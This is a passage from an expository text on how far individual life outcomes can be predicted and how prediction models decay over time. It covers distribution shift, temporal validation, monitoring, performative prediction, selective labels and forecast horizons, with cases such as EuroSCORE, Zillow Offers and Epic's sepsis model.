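Individual lifespans are also hard to predict, even though age, illness and smoking all strongly affect the risk of death. Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity*, compared 12 models using more than 150 predictors from the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The models were fairly good at identifying people at higher risk of death but left most of the variation in individual lifespans unexplained. Machine-learning models were about as accurate as traditional statistical ones. Accuracy was lower for men, Black Americans and people with less education, and the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) reports that such disparities persisted whichever model the researchers used.

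When a sample mixes ages, a model can rank people by risk of death quite well from age alone. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) avoids this by studying a single birth cohort. Social and demographic characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in lifespan in that cohort, despite large differences in average lifespan between groups. An insurer could price a whole group accurately and still have little idea when any one member would die.

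### What the files left out

To find out why predictions fail, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the American survey. They focused on children whose grades at 15 had been much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduced the temptation to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

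Lundberg and colleagues divide squared error into two parts, much as Catt divides log loss. Suppose two children have identical files but grade averages of 2 and 4. The best prediction for both is 3, with an average squared error of 1. Lundberg and colleagues call this *irreducible error* because no model can do better with those files. If a model predicts 2.5 for both, the average squared error is 1.25. The extra 0.25 is *learning error*, which comes from failing to find the right average.

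The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after data collection ended. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a stable childhood until her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella's schoolwork collapsed. A much smaller change affected Charles, who attended an online school. For one term he worked in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

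Other facts were true when the children were 9, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. Her average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. In Hennessey's case, the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. Hennessey chose "not very close" to describe her relationship with her mother, which did not convey that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

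These cases show how predictions can go wrong, but 40 families are too few to show how much of the total error each cause produces. People can also find a convincing reason for almost any result once they know it. Many children lose a parent without failing at school, so even a file that recorded the death of Bella's father would not have been enough to predict her grades with certainty.

Adding variables to the files can lower irreducible error but raise learning error, because the model has more to estimate from the same number of families. With 1,000 variables, a model that allows for every pair of them to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the Challenge offered 2,121 training families. Training on more families reduces learning error, but not the error that comes from facts missing from every file.

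### Whether the limit is inherent

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that "irreducible" error always depends on the information a study used, although the word can suggest a limit set by nature. Better measurement of the predictors or the outcome could lower the error, as could a better model. Some pure randomness may remain, but nobody can tell when all the reducible error has been removed, so Yan and Rahal think researchers should speak only of how predictable something is with present data and technology.

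They also argue that newer methods are beginning to achieve high accuracy, and one of the works they cite introduced life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In Sivak and colleagues' competition, a version of life2vec adapted to predict births scored 0.57, as did a large language model given people's life histories as text. An established method based on decision trees scored 0.59. These scores are for only one outcome, and the registers excluded sensitive medical records, so life2vec may do better elsewhere. But they make it less likely that a more sophisticated model will find much that older ones missed in the same records.

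Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Challenge's low scores do not establish that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Small samples, missing variables or badly chosen outcomes could also explain the scores, and the Challenge cannot rule these out because it had three times as many variables as families. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the narrower conclusion that accuracy is very likely to be low on the data typically available, particularly for young and marginalized people.

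For an institution, that narrower conclusion matters more than the philosophical one. A welfare office has to decide with the records it can obtain today, even if a perfect file might have predicted Bella's grades. The dispute does matter when the office decides how to spend money. The Dutch results suggest that asking people a relevant question may be a better use of money than buying a larger model. However, an applicant who knows that her answer will affect a decision has a reason to slant it in her favor, unlike the people who answered an anonymous research survey.

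### When a weak prediction can still rank people

A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 families will be evicted. A model puts 100 families in a high-risk group, where 20 will be evicted, and 900 in a low-risk group, where 30 will be. Predicting 5% for every family gives a Brier score of 0.0475, while the model's predictions of 20% for the high-risk group and 3.3% for the low-risk group give 0.045. The model's R² is 1 − 0.045/0.0475, or about 0.05, which is close to the Challenge's weaker results.

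If a city has 100 places in a rent-assistance program, the model lets it reach 20 of the 50 families who need help, while choosing at random would reach five on average. The ranking is useful to the city because helping a family that would have managed anyway does little harm. But a landlord who used the same list to turn away tenants would reject 80 families who were never going to be evicted. The model can change a decision only if the eviction risk that triggers action is set between 3.3% and 20%, because otherwise families on and off the list get the same treatment.

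Even an accurate ranking may add little to what an institution could do without it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly ten years of data from a system that estimates each student's risk of dropping out. The system ranked students accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that it had no benefit.

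They then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They argue a rule using only facts about students' surroundings, such as their school and district, could target help just as efficiently. In Wisconsin the risk of dropping out depends heavily on where a student goes to school, so the state could direct money to the struggling schools without scoring any child. The argument would be weaker where risk varied mostly among students at the same school.

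### How fast accuracy falls with time

Few studies of individual lives change only how far ahead they predict. The American survey studies all predicted outcomes six years ahead from age 9, and the Dutch competition predicted outcomes up to three years ahead. Comparing them would not isolate the effect of time, because they also differ in country, outcome and measure of accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues compared several horizons for the same questions, but those questions were about countries.

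Predictions about people's lives probably become less accurate further ahead, for the same reasons as in lending and weather. Yan and Rahal give the example of a voter whose choice is easier to predict at the next election than three elections later. None of this shows how steep the decline is, and it probably differs by outcome. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the horizon is very short, such as a day, or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one.

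Cantrell and colleagues call for research on how quickly predictions become less accurate as they look further ahead, and consider the Dutch and Nordic registers well suited to studying different horizons. A researcher could take one group of people, use only their records up to a single date, and predict the same outcome one, two, four and six years later. An agency can run the same test on its own past cases.

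## How long a model stays valid once it is in use

An agency that tests a model on its own past cases learns how well the model would have worked then, but conditions keep changing after training ends. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is now used on, is the main reason models go out of date. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that because a successful test covers only one place during one period, every clinical model has an expiry date, though it is usually unstated.

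### Three kinds of change

The people a model is applied to can change. A bank that starts advertising to students will get younger applicants with shorter credit histories. The change may do little harm if the bank's model has learned correctly how age and credit history affect risk. But if the model was trained on data from few such people, its estimates for them will be rough.

The link between features and outcomes can also change, so the same facts about a person imply a different risk. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how its predictions compared with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%,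 so the predicted risk had gone from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual rate. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while better anesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably made patients with the same features more likely to survive.

Changes in how staff record data are easy to miss because the people they describe have not changed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. In 91% of them, the heart rate was recorded as 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. No recorded value fell between 40 and 120. If the hospital bought monitors that filled in the true rate, the model would receive values such as 80, which were absent from its training data.

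Van Calster and colleagues give another example, a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, symptoms, type of scanner and urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from clues about how the hospital worked, which a new scanner could suddenly change. Even more careful measurement can make predictions worse if the model was trained on rougher measurements. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real cases in which a new way of measuring a predictor worsened a model's calibration.

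The three kinds of change often occur together. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, radiology reports from 2018–2022 differed from those of 2017 in the patients' ages, the share with fractures, the vocabulary and the software version.

### How fast models decay

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy declined with model age in 91% of 128 pairings of model type and dataset. The 32 datasets covered hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and weather, and the four types of model ranged from a linear regression to a neural network. The researchers trained each model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training. They did this for 20,000 random combinations of start date and model age. Accuracy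 declined even though every type of model had started with an R² of 0.7–0.9 and the researchers had left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome.

The 91% measures how common decay was, and Vela and colleagues give no average drop in performance. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low while the gap between the best and worst results widened. All the predictions were for the next day at most, so a short forecast horizon does not guarantee that a model will stay valid for long.

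On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that the causes of decay lie in the models rather than the data, but their results better support the weaker claim that the choice of model affects how much damage a change in the data does. If new cases followed exactly the same pattern as the old ones, a fixed model's average error would stay the same, so something in the data must have changed even where the outcome looked steady. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can follow a slowly rising share price only until the price passes its maximum in that data. After that, every prediction will be too low.

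In medicine, a model's ranking of patients by risk often stays accurate longer than its probabilities do. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which Davis and others trained several models to predict kidney injury, using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the share of patients with kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE's AUC showed no steady decline either, even as its predictions rose to nearly three times the actual death rate.

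*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a test from Hong Kong in which researchers trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested every model on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, only slightly below the 0.878 of the model trained on data nine years newer. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, so age was not the only influence. These AUCs measure how well the models ranked patients by risk, not how well they were calibrated.

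Calibration can also fail quickly. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model tested on 152 later patients who closely resembled the original ones. Its AUC was 0.88, but its calibration slope was 0.58. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. If the model had no other fault, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of about 78%, and a predicted 10% to about 22%. Since the patients had hardly changed, the cause may have been overfitting to the first cohort rather than the passage of time.

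A hospital that uses a model only to rank patients for its ten beds may be able to keep it for years, but a bank that compares each predicted probability with a threshold will start making wrong decisions as soon as the probabilities drift.

### Why a random split hides decay

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they held back from training. If the records run from 2019 to 2024, the training and test data both contain people from every year. The test therefore does not show how well the model predicts for a year it was not trained on, which it always has to do once it is in use.

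The remedy is to split the data by date, training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* describes a model for predicting success in fertility treatment that was trained on 6,166 treatment cycles from 2019–2022 and tested on 1,607 cycles from 2023 and the first half of 2024. Results on later patients can differ substantially from those on a random test set. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, a model for cancer patients had an AUC of 0.724 on a random test set and 0.663 on patients from a later period at the same hospital. Its calibration appeared sound in the random test but was clearly off in the later one.

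Testing a model on later data can also show that it has lost its predictive skill. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested two models on later years of the same online therapy service. The model that predicted who would complete treatment still had a modest ability to rank patients. The model that predicted early dropout had essentially the same Brier score as a forecast that gave every patient the average dropout rate.

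When data are split by date to test a model, the training data must be at least as old as the forecast horizon is long. To test how well a model built in January 2022 would have predicted two-year defaults, a bank may train only on people who applied before January 2020. If it trains on everyone who applied before 2022, it uses outcomes that were not yet known in January 2022, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

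Testing a model on one later period shows only the effects of changes that occurred in that period. Vela and colleagues repeat the test for many start dates, which shows how error varies with a model's age. An institution can use the resulting curve of error against age to estimate how long a model will stay valid, but the estimate won't account for any kind of shock that is absent from the institution's records.

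### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring starts with the figures available on the day of a decision: the share of missing values, the average and range of each feature, the spread of scores, and the share of applicants refused. A sudden jump in any of these can reveal a broken data feed within hours, but they can't show whether the predictions are still right. Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate through large drifts in their data, while others failed without any visible change. They warn against using data drift alone to trigger retraining.

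Only outcomes can show whether a model in use is still valid. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracks two measures in hospital models, the AUC and the gap between predicted and observed risk. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, so it can update both measures often. A lender whose model predicts two years ahead must wait at least two years, and usually longer, for full evidence that the model has failed.

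Suppose a bank makes 500 loans a month, of which 5% normally default within two years. In early June 2027, the local economy changes and the model becomes wrong. The first affected borrowers complete their two years in June 2029. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At about 25 defaults per month of lending, the bank needs four months of loans to reach 100, so it has to wait until the end of September 2029. By then it has made 14,000 loans using the faulty model.

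The bank gets partial evidence sooner because it learns of each default when it happens, though it must wait the full two years to confirm that a borrower has not defaulted. It can compare new borrowers' defaults in their first six months with those of earlier borrowers at the same stage. This works only if early defaults still indicate how many will follow.

The bank then needs an alarm threshold. Vela and colleagues count a model as accurate while its squared error is less than double its value at training. The bank could instead count the defaults among each month's 500 loans. It expects 25, with a standard deviation of about 5. An alarm that sounds below 16 or above 34 would go off by chance about once every 20 months. If the true default rate rose to 7%, that alarm would have a roughly even chance of sounding each month. An alarm that sounds only at 40 or more defaults would nearly eliminate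 false alarms, but at a 7% default rate it would sound in only about one month in five. As with the loan threshold, the right setting depends on which costs the bank more, a false alarm or a missed change.

After an alarm, staff should check for a recording fault before they change the model. If the model still ranks cases well and only its probabilities have drifted, recalibration may be enough. For EuroSCORE, that could mean multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by the same factor, about 0.35 by 2011, to bring the average prediction down to the observed rate. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists larger repairs, such as adjusting parts of the model, adding predictors or refitting it from scratch. A complete refit is not usually the first choice in medicine, because a model trained only on a small set of new data can fit chance patterns.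 Adding older data makes the sample larger but less current.

Some institutions retrain their models on a schedule. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart-disease risk, update it every year. An institution can also set an expiry date for any model before putting it into use. Retraining has risks too. Vela and colleagues note that a retrained model can lose things it had learned, or turn out differently because of a random setting. They add that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

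### When predictions change the outcome

Retraining works best when the new data are independent of the model, but often they are not. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A performative effect is a change in the outcome caused by the prediction or by a decision based on it.

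Suppose a bank predicts the number of defaults per 1,000 loans and sets its interest rate accordingly. The actual number is 10 + 0.5 × the prediction. The bank predicts 10 and sees 15 defaults. It retrains, predicts 15 and sees 17.5 on average. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, where the prediction matches the outcome. In general, this stable point is 10 / (1 − b), where b is how much each additional predicted default raises the actual number (0.5 here).

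If the bank instead responds to a high prediction by offering easier payment plans, b might be −0.5. The predictions then swing above and below 6.7 by smaller and smaller amounts. If b is above 1, each correction makes the next error larger.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 |
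| Settles at | 20 | 6.7 | Never |

Perdomo and colleagues use the same formula, with 1 in place of 10, to show when retraining fails to converge. Under their general theorem, retraining converges to a single stable point if ε, a measure of how far the data move when the model changes, is smaller than γ/β. Here γ describes how sharply the model's penalty for errors curves, and β describes how quickly the penalty's slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1.

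A stable model can be accurate and still do harm. The bank's prediction of 20 defaults per 1,000 is exactly right, but the bank's pricing causes half of those defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however strongly predictions affect the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

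A stable model does not always have the smallest error either. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the true probability of an outcome for one group is a base of 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 72.2%, which matches the true probability it produces. A prediction of 75% raises the true probability to 72.5%, so it is slightly wrong. Its average squared error is still lower, because it pushes people towards the more likely outcome and so makes them easier to predict.

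Thresholds can prevent a model from ever reaching a stable point. Suppose a hospital gives a treatment to patients whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. For one group, the risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it. A model that predicts 40% triggers the treatment, and the records then show 20%. When the hospital retrains the model on those records, it predicts 20%, so the treatment stops and the risk returns to 40%. Anyone monitoring the first model would have concluded that it overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although 40% was the correct risk without treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that T-MACS, a model that emergency departments use for suspected heart problems, can similarly become less accurate as a result of being used.

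Applicants can also respond to a model by changing their data. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this using 18,357 real credit records, with imaginary applicants who adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. In a version with two features, retraining settled down when applicants could change little and oscillated when they could change a lot. This work assumes that the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) instead lets new data depend on earlier data as well as on the model. This fits lending better, since someone a bank refused last year may have a thinner credit file this year.

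### Outcomes that nobody observes

Caruana and colleagues recount a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another system that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

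Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted low risk would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The project's researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that one error, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the network contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

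Testing on later patients would not have exposed the fault, because those with asthma would still have gone to intensive care. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer type of model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains this too. A doctor can inspect and edit the model's separate parts, but editing helps only when somebody knows enough medicine to recognize a suspicious pattern. The model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression on their data, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843.

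Raji and colleagues recommend predicting a separate outcome for each possible decision, such as the risk of death with and without admission. This requires records of similar people who received different decisions. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the data can't show what would have happened to them at home.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that an institution observes only for people who received a certain decision. A bank, for example, sees repayment only when it lends, so some of its model's errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose the model predicts a 12% default risk for self-employed applicants whose true risk is 6%. If the bank refuses anyone above 10%, it rejects them all and gets no repayment data that could reveal the mistake. If the model had predicted 6% when the true risk was 12%, the bank would have lent to them and eventually discovered the error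 from their defaults.

A bank can get the missing evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the extra losses. Hospitals have less freedom to experiment because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

### Risk tools after bail reform

Bail risk tools can become outdated when court policies change. Raji and colleagues draw on Koepke and Robinson's 2018 argument about "zombie predictions", which are based on conditions that no longer exist. Bail reform often introduces measures that help defendants return to court, such as court date reminders. A risk tool trained on older cases doesn't account for this help and may overstate the risk. Liu and colleagues note that new models are often introduced alongside other policy changes, so a bail tool may already be out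 of date when courts start using it.

Suppose that 20 in 100 defendants of a certain kind used to miss court, and that text-message reminders would cut this to 12. The tool still gives each of them a risk of 20%. If judges detain everyone above 15%, they will jail people whose present risk is below that limit. The court can't observe whether detained defendants would have appeared, so it gets no new data with which to correct the 20% by retraining. Some judges may release a few of these defendants anyway, but perhaps because of something they noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The outcomes of those few would then be a poor guide to the rest. The same problem affects studies that compare judges with a model.

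Some older tools may not overstate risk, because a reform may also lead courts to release people whom they would once have detained. The old records contain no outcomes for such people, so their risk could be higher or lower than the tool predicts. To find out, a court would have to follow defendants released under the new rules and compare the number who return to court with the number the tool predicted.

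## Matching the forecast horizon to the decision

An accurate, up-to-date bail score is useless if it reaches the judge after the hearing. Other forecasts arrive in time but cover too little of the period the decision affects, as when a lender uses a 24-month credit score to approve a 72-month loan.

One condition covers both problems. Let L be the time an institution needs to act on a forecast, C the commitment period, and H the furthest horizon at which the forecast is still informative (the end of Catt's informative horizon set, if the set has no gaps). A decision made today takes effect after L and binds until L + C, so the forecast covers it only if

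L + C ≤ H

Suppose a town needs two weeks to hire extra snowplow drivers and hires them for four weeks at a time. It needs snow forecasts that are informative up to six weeks ahead. If forecasts beyond week three are no better than the average of past winters, the condition fails. The town could offer one-week contracts, or keep drivers on call so that the hiring time L falls almost to zero and contracts can run for nearly three weeks. It could also keep the four-week contracts and use past winters to decide how many drivers to hire for the later weeks. That may be a good decision, but a better weather model using the same data would barely improve it.

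### Planning far ahead and committing to one step

Many decisions come in a sequence, so an institution can plan further ahead than it commits. Engineers call this method *receding-horizon control*, or model predictive control, and use it to run systems such as chemical plants. The controller forecasts conditions over a long period and works out the best series of actions for that period. It then carries out only the first action, measures the result, forecasts again and makes a new plan. The method gets its name because the end of the planning period moves one step later each time.

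A reservoir manager needs a plan for the whole summer, because planning only one week ahead would give no reason to save water for August. But a forecast made in April contains little information about August's rain, so the manager commits only to this week's release and plans again next week. Each new plan requires new measurements, but the model doesn't need to be retrained.

The earlier example series, with a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, illustrates the benefit of forecasting again before each action. A planner who fixes five actions at once faces squared errors of at least 19%, 34%, 47%, 57% and 65% of the series' variance, an average of 44%. A planner who uses the same model but forecasts again before every action faces 19% each time, less than half that average.

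Revising a plan also costs money, because staff need new schedules and suppliers charge for changed orders. How often to revise therefore depends partly on how quickly forecasts become outdated. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, compared sales forecasts for 966 companies and found that every model was less accurate when a company's customer base was highly volatile. They recommend more frequent updates and wider margins of error for companies with small or volatile customer bases.

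Receding-horizon control helps only when the first step leaves later choices open. If the first step is to demolish a building, the decision can't be reversed when the forecast is updated the following week.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

Suppose a company is considering renting a shop for a year. Local demand will be either high or low all year. The shop will earn $10,000 a month if demand is high and lose $10,000 a month if it is low, and one month of trading will show which it is. A weak forecast puts the chance of high demand at 40%.

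The forecast is good enough for a monthly rental but not for a one-year lease that the company can't break. If the company rents by the month, it can leave after losing $10,000 or stay and earn $120,000. The average result is 0.4 × 120,000 − 0.6 × 10,000, a gain of $42,000. If it signs the lease, the average result is 0.4 × 120,000 − 0.6 × 120,000, a loss of $24,000.

Now suppose the chance of high demand is 60% and only the lease is available. Signing today gains $24,000 on average. But the company could wait a month, watch a competitor's sales to learn whether demand is high, and sign for the remaining 11 months only if it is. That gains 0.6 × 110,000, or $66,000, on average. Waiting is worth $42,000 more than signing today because it avoids a 40% chance of losing $120,000 and gives up only a 60% chance of earning $10,000.

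Each commitment is justified when the chance of high demand exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), the same formula used for the bank's loan threshold. A false positive now means committing when demand turns out to be low, and a false negative means missing a profit by not committing when demand turns out to be high.

| Choice | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Chance of high demand needed |
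|---|---|---|---|
| Rent by the month, or not at all | $10,000 | $120,000 | 7.7% |
| Sign the lease today, or never | $120,000 | $120,000 | 50% |
| Sign the lease today, or wait a month | $120,000 | $10,000 | 92.3% |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something that could change its decision. If it learns nothing about demand during the month, signing later gains $22,000 on average instead of $24,000. Waiting can also do permanent harm. A doctor who delays treating sepsis until the forecast improves may no longer be able to save the patient.

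### Zillow Offers

In 2018 the US property website Zillow began buying homes directly from their owners, renovating them and selling them on. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said the business, Zillow Offers, had depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the aim had been to act as a "market maker" and profit from handling many purchases and sales, rather than bet on prices. Zillow had tested the idea with historical data and simulations. It also set a public target of keeping its average result per home within 2% of breaking even.

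Before interest, Zillow made 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5–7% per home in the fourth. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports a plan to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, the target allowed a gain or loss of up to $8,000 per home, and the expected loss was $20,000–28,000.

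The spring profit was also a forecasting failure, since it was nearly three times the limit Zillow had set. Barton acknowledged that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions. Zillow could have treated the unexpected gain as a warning while it was still making money. Instead, it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

In the results it published that November, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240–265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, nearly half the combined total. Most of these would come from homes it had already contracted to buy, and still planned to buy even though it now expected to lose money on them. Closing the business would cost a further $175–230 million and eliminate about a quarter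 of the company's jobs.

The commitment period had also grown because a shortage of renovation workers delayed sales. Barton said that longer holding times would expose the company to more price changes. In the condition above, C was rising while H stayed the same or shrank. Zillow still had 10,000 homes at the start of 2022 and did not finish selling them until the middle of the year, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Focused On The Future As It Reports Q4, Year-End Losses*.

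Barton's main reason for closing was that price forecasts had proved far less reliable than Zillow had thought possible. The business needed to grow to become consistently profitable, and with errors of that size, growth would have required too much capital and made earnings too volatile. He added that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. He decided against blaming the pandemic and adjusting the models because he thought it naive to assume that no similar shock would follow.

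This is the company's own explanation, and blaming unpredictable home prices reflects better on management than saying the company bought too many homes too fast. Both explanations may be true. In his prepared remarks, Barton did not describe how much freedom staff had to change a price that a model produced, so his account supports a conclusion about committing money to forecasts, but not about whether human reviewers would have set better prices.

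### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals work with much shorter horizons. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021 Wong and others published one of several outside evaluations that found the model poorly calibrated and poor at ranking patients by risk. Its AUC in such evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

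The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises because of the order comes too late to inform that decision. The alert can still count as a success in an evaluation if the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later. In 2024 Kamran and others therefore evaluated sepsis models on the period before treatment began.

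Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran a similar test on Epic's original model and the version released in 2022, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, the new version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original. When the researchers used only scores from before clinicians had first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests they suspect sepsis, the new version's AUC fell slightly, to 0.80–0.90. The original did not maintain even moderate accuracy.

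Measuring from the clinicians' first order also shortens the apparent warning time. At Oregon Health & Science University, correct alerts came a median of 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before the clinicians' first order. At Emory Healthcare the medians were 1.9 and 1.4 hours. Some patients could not be given a warning because the model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patient met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the accuracy figures leave out some of the fastest cases.

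The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues set an alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site, then checked how often sepsis followed a score above it within each of three periods. The last column below is calculated from their results using the threshold formula.

| Sepsis begins within | AUC | Alerts per correct alert | How many times worse a missed case must be than a needless response |
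|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 24–69 | 23–68 |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 21–35 | 20–34 |
| The rest of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 4–8 | 3–7 |

As the horizon lengthens, the model gets slightly worse at ranking patients, but a larger share of its alerts are correct because more patients develop sepsis over several days than over four hours. A hospital that chose its horizon by the share of correct alerts would always choose the longest, even though an alert for sepsis some time in the next week gives a nurse little reason to act tonight.

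The forecast horizon should depend on the planned response. Wong and colleagues suggest that results over the whole stay could help a hospital decide whom to put on a sepsis watchlist, a step that requires few resources and that staff can easily reverse. Urgent treatment requires evidence about the next few hours, and most alerts are false over that period. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number staff must handle but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

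Hospitals were already using the new version during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotic orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large bias less likely. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

### An accounting rule for where forecasting stops

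US accounting rules require lenders to decide how far ahead they can forecast. Under the current expected credit losses (CECL) standard, a lender must set aside an allowance for the losses it expects over the whole contractual term of its loans, after accounting for early repayment. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses* explains that the lender uses forecasts for as long as they are "reasonable and supportable" and then reverts to historical loss rates. It may revert immediately, in a straight line, or by any other systematic and rational method. For the period beyond its forecasts, it may adjust the historical rates for differences in the loans, but not for expected economic conditions.

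Suppose a bank has $100 million of five-year loans that have historically lost 1% a year. It expects a recession to raise losses to 2.5% in the first year and 2% in the second, and it can't support a forecast beyond that. If it reverts to the historical 1% in the third year, it expects total losses of 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 7.5%, and sets aside $7.5 million (ignoring repayments during the term). If it instead assumes 1.5% in the third year and 1% after that, it sets aside $8 million. If it used only the first year of the forecast, it would set aside $6.5 million, and if it extended the second year's 2% to the end, it would set aside $10.5 million.

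The length of the forecast period therefore matters a lot, and CECL sets no minimum or maximum. The period may differ between types of loan and between inputs such as unemployment and property values. Large US banks also run stress tests that forecast nine quarters ahead, but the Federal Reserve's *FAQ New Accounting Standards on Financial Instruments Credit Losses* says they should not adopt that period automatically. Each bank must justify the forecast period it uses for CECL.

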